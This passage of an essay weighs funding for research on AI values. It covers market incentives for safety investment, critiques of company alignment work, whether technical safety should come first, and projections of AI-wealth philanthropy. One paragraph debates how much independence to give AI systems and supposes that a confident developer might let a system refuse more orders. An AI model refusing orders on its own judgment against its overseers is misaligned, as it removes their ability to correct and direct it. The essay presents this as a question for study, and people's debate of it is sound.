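*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when the profit motive leads companies to make AI safer. In this model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies then decide whether to add training of their own, and finally compete for customers.

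The agencies have an incentive to invest in safety. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking costs its agency money, and an agency with lower costs can take business from its rivals. Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because it isn't fully compensated for the benefits of its safety training. A legal minimum level of safety would raise investment, but a strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

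The model is only partly relevant to values research. It leaves out catastrophic risks and has not been tested against what companies spend. It also takes the goal as given, by defining "safe" as avoiding accidents that cost an agency money. An agency would pay to stop its chatbot from inventing refund rules, but it has much less reason to find out whether the chatbot should talk a customer out of a holiday she can't afford. The model therefore supports the view that companies will fund some research on values, and helps explain which questions they will leave out.

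*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* is more critical of the work companies do produce. It cites a criticism that the current focus on technical fixes, along with warnings that AI could threaten human survival, helps developers avoid accountability. It also objects that companies promise to benefit "humanity" without acknowledging how much people differ. A reader who rejects the charge about motives can still accept that outsiders should check a company's choices.

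Donors can avoid paying for work that would happen anyway by funding research that companies have little reason to do or publish. This idea is familiar in AI safety. Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, for example, is partly about which alignment problems the industry will solve by itself. In values research, good candidates for outside money include comparisons between rival companies' principles and studies of people who never use the companies' products. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that some changes to AI character would bring large benefits with few drawbacks. Companies may readily adopt such changes once somebody else has found them.

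### Should technical safety come first?

Choosing good values for an AI system achieves little if nobody can make it follow them. A reader of the LessWrong version of *AI character is a big deal* objected that the essay seemed to assume character training would work roughly as intended, even in situations unlike those in training. The reader wrote that this confidence would be controversial even among AI company employees who work on these techniques.

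This is a good reason to spend much more on technical safety than on values research, as funders already do, but a weaker reason to put off values research altogether. Doubling the current $18 million would take less than 1% of the money for AI safety, even if the whole increase came from there. It also wouldn't necessarily take many researchers away, since a political theorist who studies citizens' assemblies is unlikely to be good at finding faults inside a neural network.

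Unreliable training also affects which values developers should choose. If developers can't be sure that a system has learned good values, they have a stronger reason to make it accept correction, even when it believes it knows better. If they are more confident, it might be right to let it refuse more orders. Working out how much independence to allow at each level of confidence is values research, and it is most useful before developers can train values reliably.

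Waiting could also do harm. MacAskill and Davidson point to path-dependence, the way early choices can shape later ones. A company that has sold an obedient assistant to thousands of businesses may find it hard to replace it with one that sometimes refuses requests.

### How much money can the field use?

Money could soon become much less scarce. Nan Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in *intended* giving. She starts with three pools of money:

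- About $220 billion from the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI.
- About $90 billion from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.
- About $60 billion from Anthropic's employees, many of whom can have their donations matched.

Giving away 10% of the $370 billion total each year would come to $37 billion. The figure of roughly $100 billion assumes that both companies double in value and donors give 15%. Ransohoff describes this as what donors would like to spend if they found enough good things to fund, and warns that actual giving could be much lower.

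The payout rate is already much lower at the OpenAI Foundation, which has promised to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, less than 0.5% of its $220 billion stake. *The Absorption Problem*, by the head of the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, notes that the ultra-wealthy typically give about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, the $370 billion would produce $4.4 billion a year. This estimate is probably too low, because more than half of the money belongs to a foundation, and foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average, according to Ransohoff. *What if the third wave is a puddle?* (Fairless, 2026) also considers what happens if the expected wave proves small, but concedes that recent growth makes it hard to believe nothing has changed.

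Values research receives so little money that even the pessimistic figure would increase its funding substantially. If it received 0.1% of $4.4 billion, or $4.4 million, foundation funding would more than triple. If it received 0.1% of $37 billion, it would get $37 million a year, twice what companies, foundations and governments now spend on it combined.

It is less certain whether anyone could use that money well. In launching its Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds argues that the field is short of organisations. Many courses and fellowships train people for work on AI, but people who want to start an organisation get much less help. A pilot project often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders don't make grants that small. The new fund usually gives less than $150,000 per grant. It expects most of its grants to achieve little but hopes a few will achieve a great deal.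 Its argument is plausible, but EA Funds is using it to raise money and so has an interest in the conclusion.

Giving existing organisations much more money has its own problems. GiveDirectly grew from delivering $40 million a year to about $250 million in 2020, and its head says the growth nearly broke it. Many staff burned out, and in several places the charity avoided disaster only by luck. Growth also makes coordination harder. A three-person institute has three pairs of colleagues who need to understand each other. With $6 million a year, it could employ 30 people at $200,000 each, who would form 435 pairs.

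An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that charities can handle the money, since 1.8 million American nonprofits already use roughly $600 billion in donations a year. Ransohoff agrees that they could absorb another $50 billion, but doubts that the new donors would find enough projects they like. For values research, universities are the obvious place to fund. They already employ thousands of philosophers, lawyers and political theorists, and a grant can free one of them from teaching for a year without anyone having to found a new organisation. A shortage of organisations is therefore less serious for values research than for work that needs, say, a new technical laboratory.

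There is little direct evidence about the supply of good projects on AI's values. The best evidence is that OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications for its ten Democratic Inputs grants. If one application in 20 was as good as the winners', OpenAI could have funded another 40 teams for $4 million. That suggests a shortage of money rather than people, but the competition was in 2023 and paid for short experiments, which are easier to staff than a research centre. Longview's $2.5 million backlog of vetted projects on digital minds suggests that a neighbouring field is short of money too.

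Anthropic has recently hired philosophers, which shows that able people are available to a company that pays several hundred thousand dollars a year. But some of these philosophers would otherwise have worked on the same questions at a university. If new donors mostly bid for the same few dozen researchers, salaries will rise and the amount of research will hardly change.

Companies and foundations don't appear to publish how many jobs in values research go unfilled, or how many good applications they reject for lack of money. A funder could learn a lot from one open competition worth $5 million. If it published how many applications were good enough to fund, including those it couldn't afford, other donors could judge much better whether another $5 million would be well spent.
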